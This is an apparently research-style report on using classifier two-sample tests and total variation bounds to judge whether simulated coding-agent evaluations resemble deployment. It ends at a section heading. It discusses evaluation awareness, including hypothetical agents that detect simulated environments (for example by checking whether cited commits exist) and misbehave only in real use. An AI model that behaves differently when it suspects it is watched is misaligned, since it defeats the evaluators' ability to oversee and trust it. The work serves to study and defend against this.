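# Classifier two-sample tests for checking that successive AI evaluation distributions are close

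## What it means for two evaluation distributions to be close

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models before release by placing them in constructed situations and recording what they do. The results are useful to the extent that a model behaves the same way in real use. Its behaviour can differ because deployment contains situations that nobody thought to test, or because the model recognises that it is being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better during the evaluation. Both problems arise from a difference between the probability distribution of inputs that evaluators draw from and the one that users produce.

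A classifier two-sample test is one way to look for a difference between two evaluation distributions. The tester takes a sample from each distribution, trains or prompts a classifier to guess which distribution an item came from, and counts how often it guesses correctly on fresh items. Accuracy well above one half shows that the distributions differ. Accuracy near one half is harder to interpret, since the model under test may notice differences that the classifier missed. The main question about using these tests on AI evaluations is how strong the classifier has to be before its failure counts as evidence that the distributions are close.

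### A coding agent and its chain

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a software repository. An evaluator may want to know how often such an agent misbehaves, for example by deleting a failing test or copying credentials out of the repository. Testing this in a real repository is risky, so the evaluator simulates one. In Petri, an automated auditing tool, a second language model called the auditor writes the scenario and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls.

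Simulated evaluations can differ from deployment in ways that models notice. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier audits in which some models said they suspected the scenario was a test in 17 to 21% of cases. For coding agents, they propose DISH, which runs the agent inside a real agent harness such as Claude Code, so that the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), tool definitions and automatic reminders match those of deployment.

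DISH makes several changes at once. A chain of distributions makes them one at a time:

- P₀: an invented system prompt, simulated tools and invented tasks.
- P₁: the real system prompt, with simulated tools and invented tasks.
- P₂: the real system prompt and real tools that run on a real file system, with invented tasks.
- P₃: the real system prompt, real tools and the tasks that users bring, which is deployment.

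We call each pair of adjacent distributions a link. We use "input" to mean everything the agent could receive in one episode of work, including how the environment would respond to each command the agent might give.

### Advantage and total variation distance

Write P and Q for the two distributions of a link. A discriminator D is a classifier that takes an input and returns 1 if it guesses Q and 0 if it guesses P. With equal numbers of inputs from each side, its accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two:

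accuracy = ½ Pr_Q[D = 1] + ½ Pr_P[D = 0] = ½ + ½ (Pr_Q[D = 1] − Pr_P[D = 1]).

The difference in the last bracket is the advantage of D, and it equals twice the accuracy minus one. Suppose that 30% of simulated repositories contain a placeholder author name such as "John Doe" and 2% of real ones do. A discriminator that looks only for the placeholder has an advantage of 0.28 and an accuracy of 64%. (A discriminator with a negative advantage becomes a useful one when the tester flips its answers, so only the size matters.)

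Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Every discriminator defines an event, the set of inputs on which it answers 1, and every event defines a discriminator, so the largest advantage any discriminator can have is TV. The discriminator that guesses Q exactly when the input is more likely under Q achieves this advantage. To see why, let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an input x under P and Q, and let B* be the set of inputs with q(x) > p(x). For any other set B, Q(B) − P(B) is the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the members of B. Removing the inputs with q(x) ≤ p(x) and adding the missing inputs with q(x) > p(x) turns B into B* and never lowers the sum. A randomised discriminator can't do better, because its advantage is an average of the advantages of deterministic ones.

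The definition covers every event, including "the agent misbehaves on this input", so a small TV is well worth establishing. But nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for coding episodes, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that no method can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, if we draw ten thousand repositories from each distribution, usually no repository will appear twice. The event "the repository is one of the ten thousand in the first sample" then separates the two samples perfectly, even when the distributions are identical.

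### Class distance

We can avoid this problem by limiting the discriminators to a class C, such as all neural networks of a given size or all programs that run within a given time. The class distance d_C(P, Q) is the largest advantage that any member of C achieves. It never exceeds TV and may be far smaller.

The idea of limiting the observer comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, wanted ciphertexts that reveal nothing to an eavesdropper with bounded computing resources. They modelled the eavesdropper as a circuit that outputs yes or no. The circuit distinguishes two messages if its probability of outputting "yes" differs between encryptions of one and encryptions of the other by more than a set threshold. That difference is the advantage defined above, and their class consists of circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with key length.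 Yao (1982), in *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions*, extended the idea to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. The sequence counts as random if no feasible procedure can tell it from truly random bits. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*, traces this history and describes randomness in this sense as "subjective to the observer". A definition of a pseudorandom generator has to specify the class of distinguishers that must be unable to tell its output from random bits.

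In learning theory, Ben-David and colleagues arrived at class distances by asking when a classifier trained on one distribution will work on another. For example, a company might train a spam filter on existing customers' email and give it to a new customer. Their H-divergence, where H is a class of classifiers, is twice the class distance, and they double TV as well. They show that when H is symmetric, meaning that it contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, an evaluator can compute the divergence between two samples by training a discriminator. The evaluator labels one sample 0 and the other 1, finds the classifier in H with the lowest error, and converts that error into the divergence.

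They also bound how far the figure from the samples can fall short of the truth. With m items from each side, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the true H-divergence exceeds the sample value by no more than

4 √((d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. This guarantee is good for small classes. For a VC dimension of one million, a modest figure for a neural network, the term drops below 2 (the largest value that the H-divergence can take) only at about 75 million items per side. In practice a tester relies instead on the accuracy of one trained discriminator on held-out data. That accuracy estimates the advantage of the one discriminator and so gives a lower bound on the class distance; it leaves open whether a better member of the class exists.

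### Adding up the links

Let m(P) be the agent's misbehaviour rate on P, the probability that it misbehaves on an input drawn from P. The evaluator can measure m(P₀) and wants m(Pₙ). The difference is a telescoping sum,

m(Pₙ) − m(P₀) = [m(P₁) − m(P₀)] + [m(P₂) − m(P₁)] + … + [m(Pₙ) − m(Pₙ₋₁)],

so the total change is at most the sum of the sizes of the changes on the links. If the real system prompt shifts the rate by at most one percentage point, real tools by at most two and real tasks by at most three, then the deployment rate lies within six points of the test rate. The true difference may be smaller, because a rise on one link can cancel a fall on another.

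Cryptographers call this the hybrid argument, and they usually use its contrapositive. If the rate changes by ε over n links, then it changes by at least ε/n on some single link. Goldwasser and Micali describe the argument as a walk on a hypercube whose corners are messages, with neighbouring corners differing in one bit. For each message, they consider the frequency with which the eavesdropping circuit outputs 1 on its encryptions. If these frequencies differ by more than ε for two messages, then a shortest walk of d steps between them must include a step between neighbours whose frequencies differ by more than ε/d. Sampling finds these neighbours. Since they differ in one bit, the circuit can be used to guess a single encrypted bit, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that this is hard.

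The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a chain. Class distances obey the triangle inequality, so the link distances add up to at least the distance between the two ends. If some discriminator in the class perfectly separates simulated repositories from real deployment, the link distances for that class sum to at least 1. The resulting bound on the change in a rate is uninformative, since a rate can never change by more than 1. Splitting the path into a hundred steps instead of three makes each step smaller but cannot reduce the total.

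A chain lets evaluators run the agent on intermediate distributions such as P₁ and P₂ and count misbehaviour there directly, even if only in small numbers. They then need a distance only for the links beyond the last such measurement. A chain also helps locate a failure. If a discriminator can distinguish P₁ from P₂ but no other successive pair, that suggests the simulated tools need repair.

### The model under test as a discriminator

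The hybrid argument needs a bound on |m(Q) − m(P)| for each link, and a discriminator's accuracy has no obvious connection to how often some other system misbehaves. A simple construction supplies the connection. Let M be the model under test, and let J be a check that reads a transcript of M's work and returns 1 if M misbehaved and 0 if it did not. Put them together:

D_M(x) = J(M(x)).

D_M takes an input and returns 0 or 1, so it is a discriminator. It returns 1 with probability m(P) on inputs from P and m(Q) on inputs from Q. Its advantage on the link is therefore exactly |m(Q) − m(P)|, the change in the misbehaviour rate. This identity holds whether or not M detects that it is being evaluated, so it covers both deliberate good behaviour under observation and ordinary sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs.

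The change in the misbehaviour rate is therefore at most TV(P, Q) for any M. If the class C contains D_M, the change is also at most the class distance d_C(P, Q). Otherwise, the class distance does not bound the change.

The proviso can fail, for example, on the link from P₂ to P₃, where real tasks replace invented ones. Suppose that the task descriptions in both distributions cite earlier commits by their Git identifiers, which are long strings of random-looking characters. The identifiers in real tasks refer to commits that exist, while the language model that wrote the invented tasks made its identifiers up. A discriminator that reads only the task text cannot tell the two kinds of identifier apart, so if nothing else differs, its advantage is zero. The agent, however, has a shell and can check with one command whether a cited commit exists. An agent that behaved well whenever the lookup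 failed and badly whenever the lookup succeeded would go from a misbehaviour rate of 0 on P₂ to a rate of 1 on P₃, even though every text-only discriminator scores at chance.

The agent's advantage in this example comes from access to the environment, so a larger text classifier would not have closed the gap. Cryptography makes a similar distinction. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random ones, even when the algorithm chooses the inputs at which it sees the function's value. That is a stronger requirement than passing tests on a fixed list of values. For an agent with tools, the matching test would let the discriminator use the same tools before it guesses.

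Ben-David and colleagues needed a combined class for a different reason. They wanted to bound the change in how often two classifiers h and h′ from H disagree when the data move from one distribution to another. The H-divergence does not bound this change, but half the divergence over a larger class, written HΔH, does. Each member of HΔH marks the inputs on which a particular pair of classifiers from H disagree.

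A two-bit example shows why the step up is necessary. Suppose a repository's instruction file calls for direct pushes half the time and pull requests the other half, and so does the task text. The agent does what the task text asks, and it misbehaves when this contradicts the instruction file. The file and the task text are independent on P and always agree on Q, so the misbehaviour rate is 50% on P and 0% on Q. A discriminator given only the file or only the task text cannot distinguish P from Q, because each option appears half the time in both. To detect the change, a discriminator must compare the file with the task text, as the agent and the check do jointly.

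Comparing transcripts instead of inputs would relax the proviso, because the transcripts already contain M's outputs and the discriminator would only have to be able to compute J. But the comparison requires transcripts of M in deployment, and an evaluator who has those can apply J to them directly and count the results.

### What a failed discriminator leaves open

If a discriminator's accuracy on fresh inputs is 64%, then TV is at least 0.28 up to sampling error, and results from other discriminators cannot lower that bound. This does not show that the agent behaves differently on the two distributions. The discriminator may be using the placeholder author names, which may have no effect on the agent. A proven gap removes the guarantee of similar behaviour that a small TV would give, but finding out whether behaviour does change requires an experiment.

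A classifier's failure to tell two distributions apart shows much less than its success would. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, note that when they "accept" the hypothesis that two distributions are equal, they mean only that they "fail to reject" it. AI evaluations have a further problem, which more data would not fix. An accuracy of 50% on a million held-out inputs is very precise evidence that one particular discriminator cannot tell the distributions apart. To conclude anything about the agent, we also need that discriminator to be close to the best in its class, and the class to contain D_M.

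A given discriminator may do worse than the best one in its class. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes, so they train on a convex surrogate for the error instead. When the discriminator is a prompted language model, the gap depends on elicitation, meaning how much of the model's ability the prompt brings out. A model that scores at chance under one prompt may do better under another, or after fine-tuning.

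Evaluators can borrow the cryptographer's definition of closeness, which considers only limited observers, but they lack the proof that made it safe to rely on. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any small circuit able to distinguish two encrypted messages would yield a small circuit for deciding quadratic residuosity, a problem in number theory that mathematicians had long failed to solve efficiently. Their proof covers even circuits nobody has thought of. They also assumed an adversary with more resources than the honest user, and Goldreich stresses that in this tradition the distinguisher may be stronger than the generator it examines. An evaluator with a simulated repository has no theorem showing that spotting the simulation would require solving a hard problem, and often has a discriminator weaker than the agent.

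### Pairwise judgements and AUROC

Much of the recent evidence on evaluation realism comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees one item from each distribution and picks the one it takes to be real. A closely related measure is AUROC, the probability that a discriminator scores a random item from one distribution above a random item from the other, with ties counting half. Pairwise accuracy and AUROC are both 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect discrimination, but neither is an accuracy on single items, so reading an AUROC of 0.75 as an advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 overstates the TV that can be inferred from it.

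The correct conversion takes a few lines. Let t stand for TV(P, Q). The two distributions overlap in a shared part of total weight 1 − t, so drawing from P amounts to drawing from the shared part with probability 1 − t and from a part peculiar to P with probability t. The same goes for Q. In a pair with one item from each, both items come from the shared part with probability (1 − t)². In that case they are two independent draws from the same distribution, shown in random order, and no judge can do better than a coin toss. Grant the judge a perfect record on all other pairs. Its accuracy A then satisfies

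A ≤ 1 − ½ (1 − t)²,

and solving for t gives

TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

The derivation doesn't require the judge to score items one at a time, so the bound holds whether A is AUROC or a judge's pairwise accuracy. At A = 0.75, it gives a minimum distance of 0.29, and a judge can reach 75% accuracy at that distance. Suppose 29% of the test items carry a telltale sign of simulation, 29% of the deployment items carry a telltale sign of reality, and everything else is identical. A judge who sees one item of each kind finds at least one sign in about half of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and is therefore right about 75% of the time.

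Ahlqvist and colleagues report a pairwise measure of this kind, the realism win rate. An instance of the model under test compares an audit transcript with a deployment transcript, and the win rate w is the share of pairs in which it ranks the audit as more realistic. The model's accuracy is therefore 1 − w, so TV is at least 1 − √(2w) when w is below one half. The table applies this bound to their results for coding audits, with and without the DISH harness.

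| Model under test, also the judge | Win rate, plain Petri | TV at least | Win rate, with DISH | TV at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 0.58 | 21% | 0.35 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 0.86 | 2% | 0.80 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 | 3% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 0.96 | 3% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 0.86 | 3% | 0.76 |

These figures are rough because the win rates are rounded, the conversion is steep near zero, and the paper's deployment side consists of two sets of 20 transcripts. The distances are between whole transcripts, so they also reflect differences in subject matter and replies as well as in the realism of the setting. Even so, the two ends look far apart. The TV distances between successive links in a chain add up to at least the distance between its ends, so for any chain joining the DISH audits of GPT-5.5 to those deployment transcripts, the sum would be roughly three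 quarters or more.

The conversion works in only one direction, so an AUROC of 0.5 does not show that TV is small, or even that the scores carry no information. Suppose a discriminator gives every simulated repository a middling score, half of the real ones a very high score, and the other half a very low score. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet checking whether each score is extreme would separate the two groups without error. Similarly, a win rate well above 50% does not show that the audits are more realistic in the sense that matters here. A judge who reliably mistakes audits for the real thing is still telling them apart, but with the labels reversed, so the bound applies with w and 1 − w exchanged.

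### Evidence pooled over several episodes

All of these distances concern a single episode. An agent that keeps notes between tasks, or that works through many tasks in one long session, can pool weak evidence from several. For k independent episodes, the overlap argument gives the ceiling at once: with probability (1 − t)ᵏ every episode comes from the shared part, so the distance between k episodes from P and k episodes from Q is at most

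1 − (1 − t)ᵏ, which is at most kt.

The hybrid argument gives kt as well, by exchanging one episode at a time.

How close the distance comes to that ceiling depends on the form of the difference. If the difference is a rare giveaway, present in 1% of simulated repositories and in no real ones, then 50 episodes contain at least one giveaway with probability 0.39, so the distance rises from 0.01 to 0.39. If the difference is spread thinly over all episodes, as when a continuous feature with a bell-shaped distribution has a slightly different mean on the two sides, the distance grows roughly with the square root of k, and 50 episodes raise it from 0.01 to only about 0.07. A per-episode distance of 0.01 is compatible with either case.

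The k-fold upper bound also holds for class distances if the class includes the single-episode discriminators made by taking a k-episode discriminator and filling its other k − 1 places with stored examples from the two distributions. The class therefore needs discriminators that can process k episodes at once. Short-context classifiers can't do this, so their failure to distinguish single episodes gives no bound for an agent that remembers fifty.

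An agent that starts each episode afresh cannot pool information across episodes, so the single-episode distance bounds the change in its misbehaviour rate per episode. The chance of at least one bad act over k episodes can still change by up to k times as much, and an evaluator may care about that chance if the act is rare and serious, such as leaking credentials.

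## The classifier two-sample test and its statistics

An evaluator who runs a discriminator on a link measures its accuracy on a finite sample, so some of that accuracy may be luck. Statisticians handle this with a two-sample test. They start from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, and they reject it if the data would be very unlikely under it. Classical tests such as the t-test compare one number per item, so they are of little use for coding episodes. *On Multivariate Goodness of Fit and Two Sample Testing* (Friedman, 2003) reduced the problem for more complicated data to training a classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab, who credit Friedman with the reduction, studied a version that uses modern classifiers and held-out accuracy, and called it the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST.

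### From a classifier to a test

Suppose an evaluator has 1,500 inputs from P₁ (simulated tools) and 1,500 from P₂ (real tools). The test has five steps:

1. Pool the inputs, and label each one 0 if it came from P₁ and 1 if it came from P₂.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it, for example into 2,000 training items and 1,000 held-out items.
3. Train a classifier on the training items to predict the label.
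4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out items.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly give.

The last step uses the distribution of the accuracy under the null hypothesis that P₁ and P₂ are the same. In that case, a held-out item gives the classifier no information about its label, so each prediction is correct with probability ½. The number of correct predictions among n held-out items then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy has mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.0158, and a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy exceeds about 0.526.

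This calculation holds for any classifier, so a poor one doesn't cause false alarms, but it does cause the test to miss real differences. A prompted language model can also serve as the classifier. It needs no training set, so the evaluator can test on every item except those used to choose the prompt.

Many practitioners replace the binomial formula with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give an accuracy as high as the real one. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two ways to do this. One can shuffle only the held-out labels, which tests whether this particular classifier beats chance, or shuffle all the labels and retrain each time, which tests whether the training procedure can produce a classifier that does. They recommend retraining, though they expect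 the difference to be negligible in large samples.

### Papers, faces and generated images

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test with two simple classifiers, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a nearest-neighbour rule. When they drew both samples from the same bell curve, the false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% or below, as it should. They then used the network to distinguish machine-learning papers by subject, at a 1% significance level. With between 138 and 394 test items, it detected the difference in all 500 trials for each of five pairs of subjects. For Bayesian inference versus deep learning, the strongest competing test detected the difference in 95% of trials. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the network detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, and two competing tests detected it in all of them.

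Making the classifiers more flexible did not significantly improve the results in these experiments. This is only weak evidence about how strong a discriminator needs to be in general, because a small network could already detect the differences tested here.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiment on generated images is more relevant to simulated evaluations. They trained image generators of varying quality and tested the output against real photographs of bedrooms and faces. When the classifier used raw pixels, its accuracy was nearly perfect for every generator, however good the pictures looked, because faint checkerboard patterns were enough to identify the generated images. When they instead ran the test on features from a network trained on natural photographs, the results separated better generators from worse ones.

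An evaluator must similarly choose which features the classifier sees. A classifier that reads raw transcripts may score 100% by detecting a formatting quirk in the simulated tools, and its accuracy then can't show whether the next version of the simulator is any better. Restricting the classifier to features that seem to matter makes its accuracy useful for comparing versions again, but the agent under test may respond to a feature that the evaluator left out.

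### How many held-out items a link needs

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when the distributions do differ. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With a true accuracy of 0.52 and 1,000 held-out items, the power is only 35%. Raising it to 80% takes about 3,900 items. For small advantages the required number is roughly 6.2 divided by the square of the advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the sample.

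ε depends on how much data the classifier is trained on, which the formula does not account for. Moving items from the training set to the held-out set makes the accuracy estimate more precise but leaves less data for training. A simple classifier needs less training data but misses complicated patterns that a flexible classifier can find only with enough data.

Now suppose the evaluator runs the test with 1,000 held-out items and observes an accuracy of 0.52. Guessing would do at least this well about one time in ten, so the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. It would be a mistake to report that the two distributions are close. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy is

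0.52 + 1.645 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000) ≈ 0.546,

which is an advantage of about 0.09. If the agent's behaviour depended on the same feature that the classifier uses, an advantage of that size would be enough for a misbehaviour rate of 1% on one side of the link to become 10% on the other.

Treating non-rejection as a pass also rewards evaluators for collecting less data. With only 100 held-out items, the test fails to detect a true classifier advantage of 0.10 about three times in four.

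### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives a confident correct answer and a lucky guess the same weight. Suppose that 4% of simulated repositories contain a giveaway and no real ones do, and that the classifier answers "simulated" only when it finds the giveaway. On a held-out set with 500 repositories of each kind, it catches 20 of the simulated ones and is right about all 500 real ones, so its accuracy is 0.52, the same unremarkable figure as before. But all 20 repositories it flagged were simulated, which would have a probability of less than one in a million if the distributions were the same.

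The evaluator can recover this information by recording the classifier's answers separately for each side. Here the rates are 4% and 0%. Separate recording also lowers the upper limit on the classifier's advantage from 0.09 to below 0.06, without any new data.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, place accuracy and scores in a common framework. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two items. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses it to compare distributions:

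MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. It is large when items resemble others from their own side more than items from the other side. Take a kernel equal to ¼ when the classifier answers 1 on both items, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier answers 1 with probability r on P and s on Q, then MMD² = ¼(r² + s² − 2rs) = ¼(r − s)². The MMD is therefore half the advantage, which is the distance of the accuracy from ½.

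If the kernel is instead the product of the classifier's scores on the two items, the MMD becomes the difference between the average scores on P and Q. This version uses the classifier's confidence. Liu and colleagues argue that discarding confidence greatly increases the statistic's variance.

They also propose a method that goes beyond both versions. A C2ST fixes a complete classifier on the training data and can only apply it to the held-out data. Their method uses the training data to learn a kernel based on a neural network's features, which leaves some freedom to find the difference in the held-out data. They train the kernel to maximise the power of the test, and report that this works better than training an ordinary classifier. This helps an evaluator who hopes to detect a bad simulator, but it doesn't provide an upper limit on the differences that the learned features miss.

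### A weak classifier can detect what it cannot measure

Neuroscientists often train a classifier to find out whether a brain region responds differently to two stimuli. Ramdas and colleagues studied how much power this indirect method loses compared with a test designed for the purpose. They considered two Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with different means and the same known covariance, and used Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the two samples with a flat boundary halfway between their means. They compared the power of the test based on this classifier's accuracy with the minimax power, the highest power that any test can guarantee in the worst case.

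The accuracy test is optimal up to a constant factor. For a fixed distance between the means, the number of items has to grow only slightly faster than √d for the power to approach 1, whereas learning an accurate classifier takes a number proportional to d. When the difference is hard to detect, the paper's formulas imply that the accuracy test needs √(2π), or about 2.5, times as many items as the best test. This factor seems too high, because the formulas use a variance of 1/(2n) for the accuracy on n held-out items, which should be 1/(4n). With the smaller variance, the factor is √π, or about 1.8.

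Kim and colleagues later developed this work. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as optimal in rate, but not in the constant, for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussians. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) shows that near-optimal tests based on classifier accuracy exist for several other classes of distributions.

All of these results concern detection. The same Gaussian model shows how badly a trained classifier can underestimate the distance. Let Ψ be the distance between the means in units of standard deviation. The best possible accuracy is Φ(Ψ/2). A linear discriminant trained on n items per side has an expected accuracy, by a formula that Ramdas and colleagues quote, of about

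Φ( (Ψ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(nΨ²)) ).

Suppose each input has 10,000 numerical features and Ψ is 0.5. The best possible discriminator is right 59.9% of the time, so TV is about 0.20. With 500 training items per side, the trained discriminator is right only 50.8% of the time, an advantage of 0.016. A test with 1,000 held-out items would reject about one time in eight. The trained discriminator would need about 330,000 training items per side to come within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy.

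The classifier in this example can represent the best rule for these Gaussians, which is linear, and its training involves no difficult optimisation. It falls short of that rule only because it has too little training data. A model under test that had learned the relevant direction elsewhere, for instance by reading millions of real repositories in pretraining, wouldn't have this limitation.

### Putting the burden of proof on closeness

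Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis. The evaluator chooses a margin δ in advance, and the null hypothesis is that the advantage is at least δ in size. A pass requires strong evidence against this hypothesis. Drug regulators use the same logic when they require a manufacturer to show that a generic drug is absorbed about as well as the original.

The evaluator computes lower and upper one-sided 95% limits on the advantage and checks that both lie within the margin. For an accuracy of 0.52 on 1,000 items, the limits are −0.01 and 0.09, so the result passes with a margin of 0.10 but fails with one of 0.05. Smaller samples widen the limits, which makes the test harder to pass.

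The table compares the two kinds of test at the 5% level. The last column assumes the classifier's true advantage is zero, the most favourable case.

| Advantage, or margin δ | Held-out items for an 80% chance of detecting it | Held-out items for an 80% chance of showing that the advantage is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 620 | 860 |
| 0.04 | 3,900 | 5,400 |
| 0.02 | 15,500 | 21,400 |
| 0.01 | 61,800 | 85,600 |

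These figures are for one link. The limit for a chain is the sum of the limits for its links, so each link needs a tighter margin than the chain as a whole.

An equivalence test solves only the problem of sampling error for a single discriminator. The linear discriminant in the Gaussian example has a true advantage of 0.016, so with enough held-out items it would pass at a margin of 0.05, even though TV is 0.20.

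*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) describes a test that looks similar but has the opposite purpose. Its null hypothesis is that two distributions are within δ of each other, where their separation is the AUROC of the best possible discriminator minus ½. This separation lies between TV/2 and TV, with TV defined as in this report's first section. (Chen and Lei print limits half as large, which are correct if TV is defined without the factor of one half.) They train a discriminator and reject the null hypothesis if its AUROC exceeds ½ + δ by more than sampling error can explain. This is valid because no discriminator can have a higher AUROC than the best one, so if any discriminator's true AUROC exceeds ½ + δ, the separation exceeds δ.

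A rejection in their test therefore shows that the distributions are more than δ apart, but a failure to reject doesn't show that they are close. They also report the smallest δ that the test doesn't reject, which is a lower confidence limit on the separation. An upper limit would require knowing how much worse the trained discriminator is than the best possible one. Chen and Lei bound this gap by twice the average error in the discriminator's estimate of the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), but that error is unknown for coding episodes.

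Chen and Lei's experiment on handwritten digits illustrates the difficulty. They compared the true labels of images with labels drawn at random from a classifier's predicted probabilities, which should be indistinguishable if the probabilities are right. A random forest and a boosted-tree model called XGBoost were both 95% accurate, but the lower limit on the separation was 0.12 for the random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. They conclude that XGBoost fits the data better. That may well be true, but their discriminator was also an XGBoost model, so it could miss the same patterns as the classifier it was checking. The same worry arises when an evaluator uses a language model to judge scenarios written by a closely related one.

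### Differences that matter to the deployed model

Before language-model agents, researchers studied the C2ST as a way to detect shifts in the inputs to deployed image classifiers, under the name "domain classifier". In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard image collections in many ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing some classes, and measured how often different methods detected the shift. The domain classifier, a deep network, detected 1% of the shifts with 10 images from the altered set, 21% with 100, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000.

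The best method overall compared the class probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to the images in the two samples, testing one class at a time. It needed no trained domain classifier, and it detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images and 79% with 10,000. An existing model has already learned useful features from a large training set, while a domain classifier has to learn them from the few images available. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a similar idea to language models, testing their hidden states for signs that a batch of prompts contains attacks.

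Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. In one collection of photographed objects, they trained an image classifier on views from one half of a full rotation and tested it on views from the other half. Their methods detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. Even the official training and test sets of handwritten digits differed significantly, because the sixes in one set slanted slightly to the right.

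To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest taking the items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new distribution, labelling them by hand, and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. An evaluator could do much the same with a coding agent by running it on the inputs that the discriminator scores as most typical of each distribution and comparing how often it misbehaves on the two sets. A difference would be direct evidence of a problem. Finding no difference would not rule one out, because the agent might respond to a feature that the discriminator missed.

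Another approach is to declare some differences harmless in advance and test for the rest. For example, real tasks may be longer than invented ones, and the evaluator may want to know whether tasks of equal length look alike. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove a limit on such tests in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. When the variable held fixed is continuous, any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for all distributions satisfying the null hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular violation. Roughly, this is because no two items share exactly the same value of a continuous variable, so the data never contain a like-for-like comparison. The problem can become solvable under further assumptions, such as that the distributions change smoothly with length.

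*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test that uses the deployed model, a classifier f trained on labelled data from P. Given a small unlabelled sample from Q, Detectron trains new classifiers of the same type as f, which must perform as well as f on P while disagreeing with f as often as possible on the sample from Q. The training objective gives less weight to disagreeing on the whole sample from Q than to one extra agreement on the training data, so agreement on P takes priority.

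The new classifiers can disagree little on the inputs from Q if the training data from P determine how a model of this type should treat them, and much more if those inputs lie outside what the training data cover. Ginsberg and colleagues measure how much disagreement is normal by running the same procedure on fresh samples from P, and raise an alarm when disagreement on Q is higher. A new background colour that has no effect on how models of this type classify an image should therefore change the result little, although a C2ST would detect it.

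They compared the methods on three shifts that lower the accuracy of the deployed classifier. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each method detected the shift, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Detectron figures are for the variant that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are.

| Shift | Items from Q | C2ST | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected images for an image benchmark | 10 | 3% | 35% |
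| | 50 | 4% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 10 | 11% | 97% |
| | 50 | 59% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records from different health systems | 10 | 15% | 45% |
| | 50 | 98% | 100% |

On the newly collected images, the C2ST detected the shift no more often than it raises false alarms, although the shift harmed the model in use. This is partly because the sample was tiny, and a C2ST has to split the 50 images between training and testing while Detectron can use them all. On the heart-disease data, the C2ST caught up with Detectron at about 40 items.

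All three shifts in these experiments reduced accuracy, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts but not how well it ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the deployed model comes from too limited a class, since the new classifiers have the same limits.

An analogous test for a coding agent would fine-tune copies of the agent to behave normally on inputs from P and differently on inputs from Q. A copy that did this on fresh inputs would be a discriminator with much the same knowledge and tools as the agent. Bounding a change in behaviour requires a discriminator class that contains the discriminator formed by the agent and the misbehaviour check, and this test comes closer to meeting that requirement. If the fine-tuning failed, better fine-tuning might still have succeeded.

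## Telescoping density-ratio estimation, with one classifier per link

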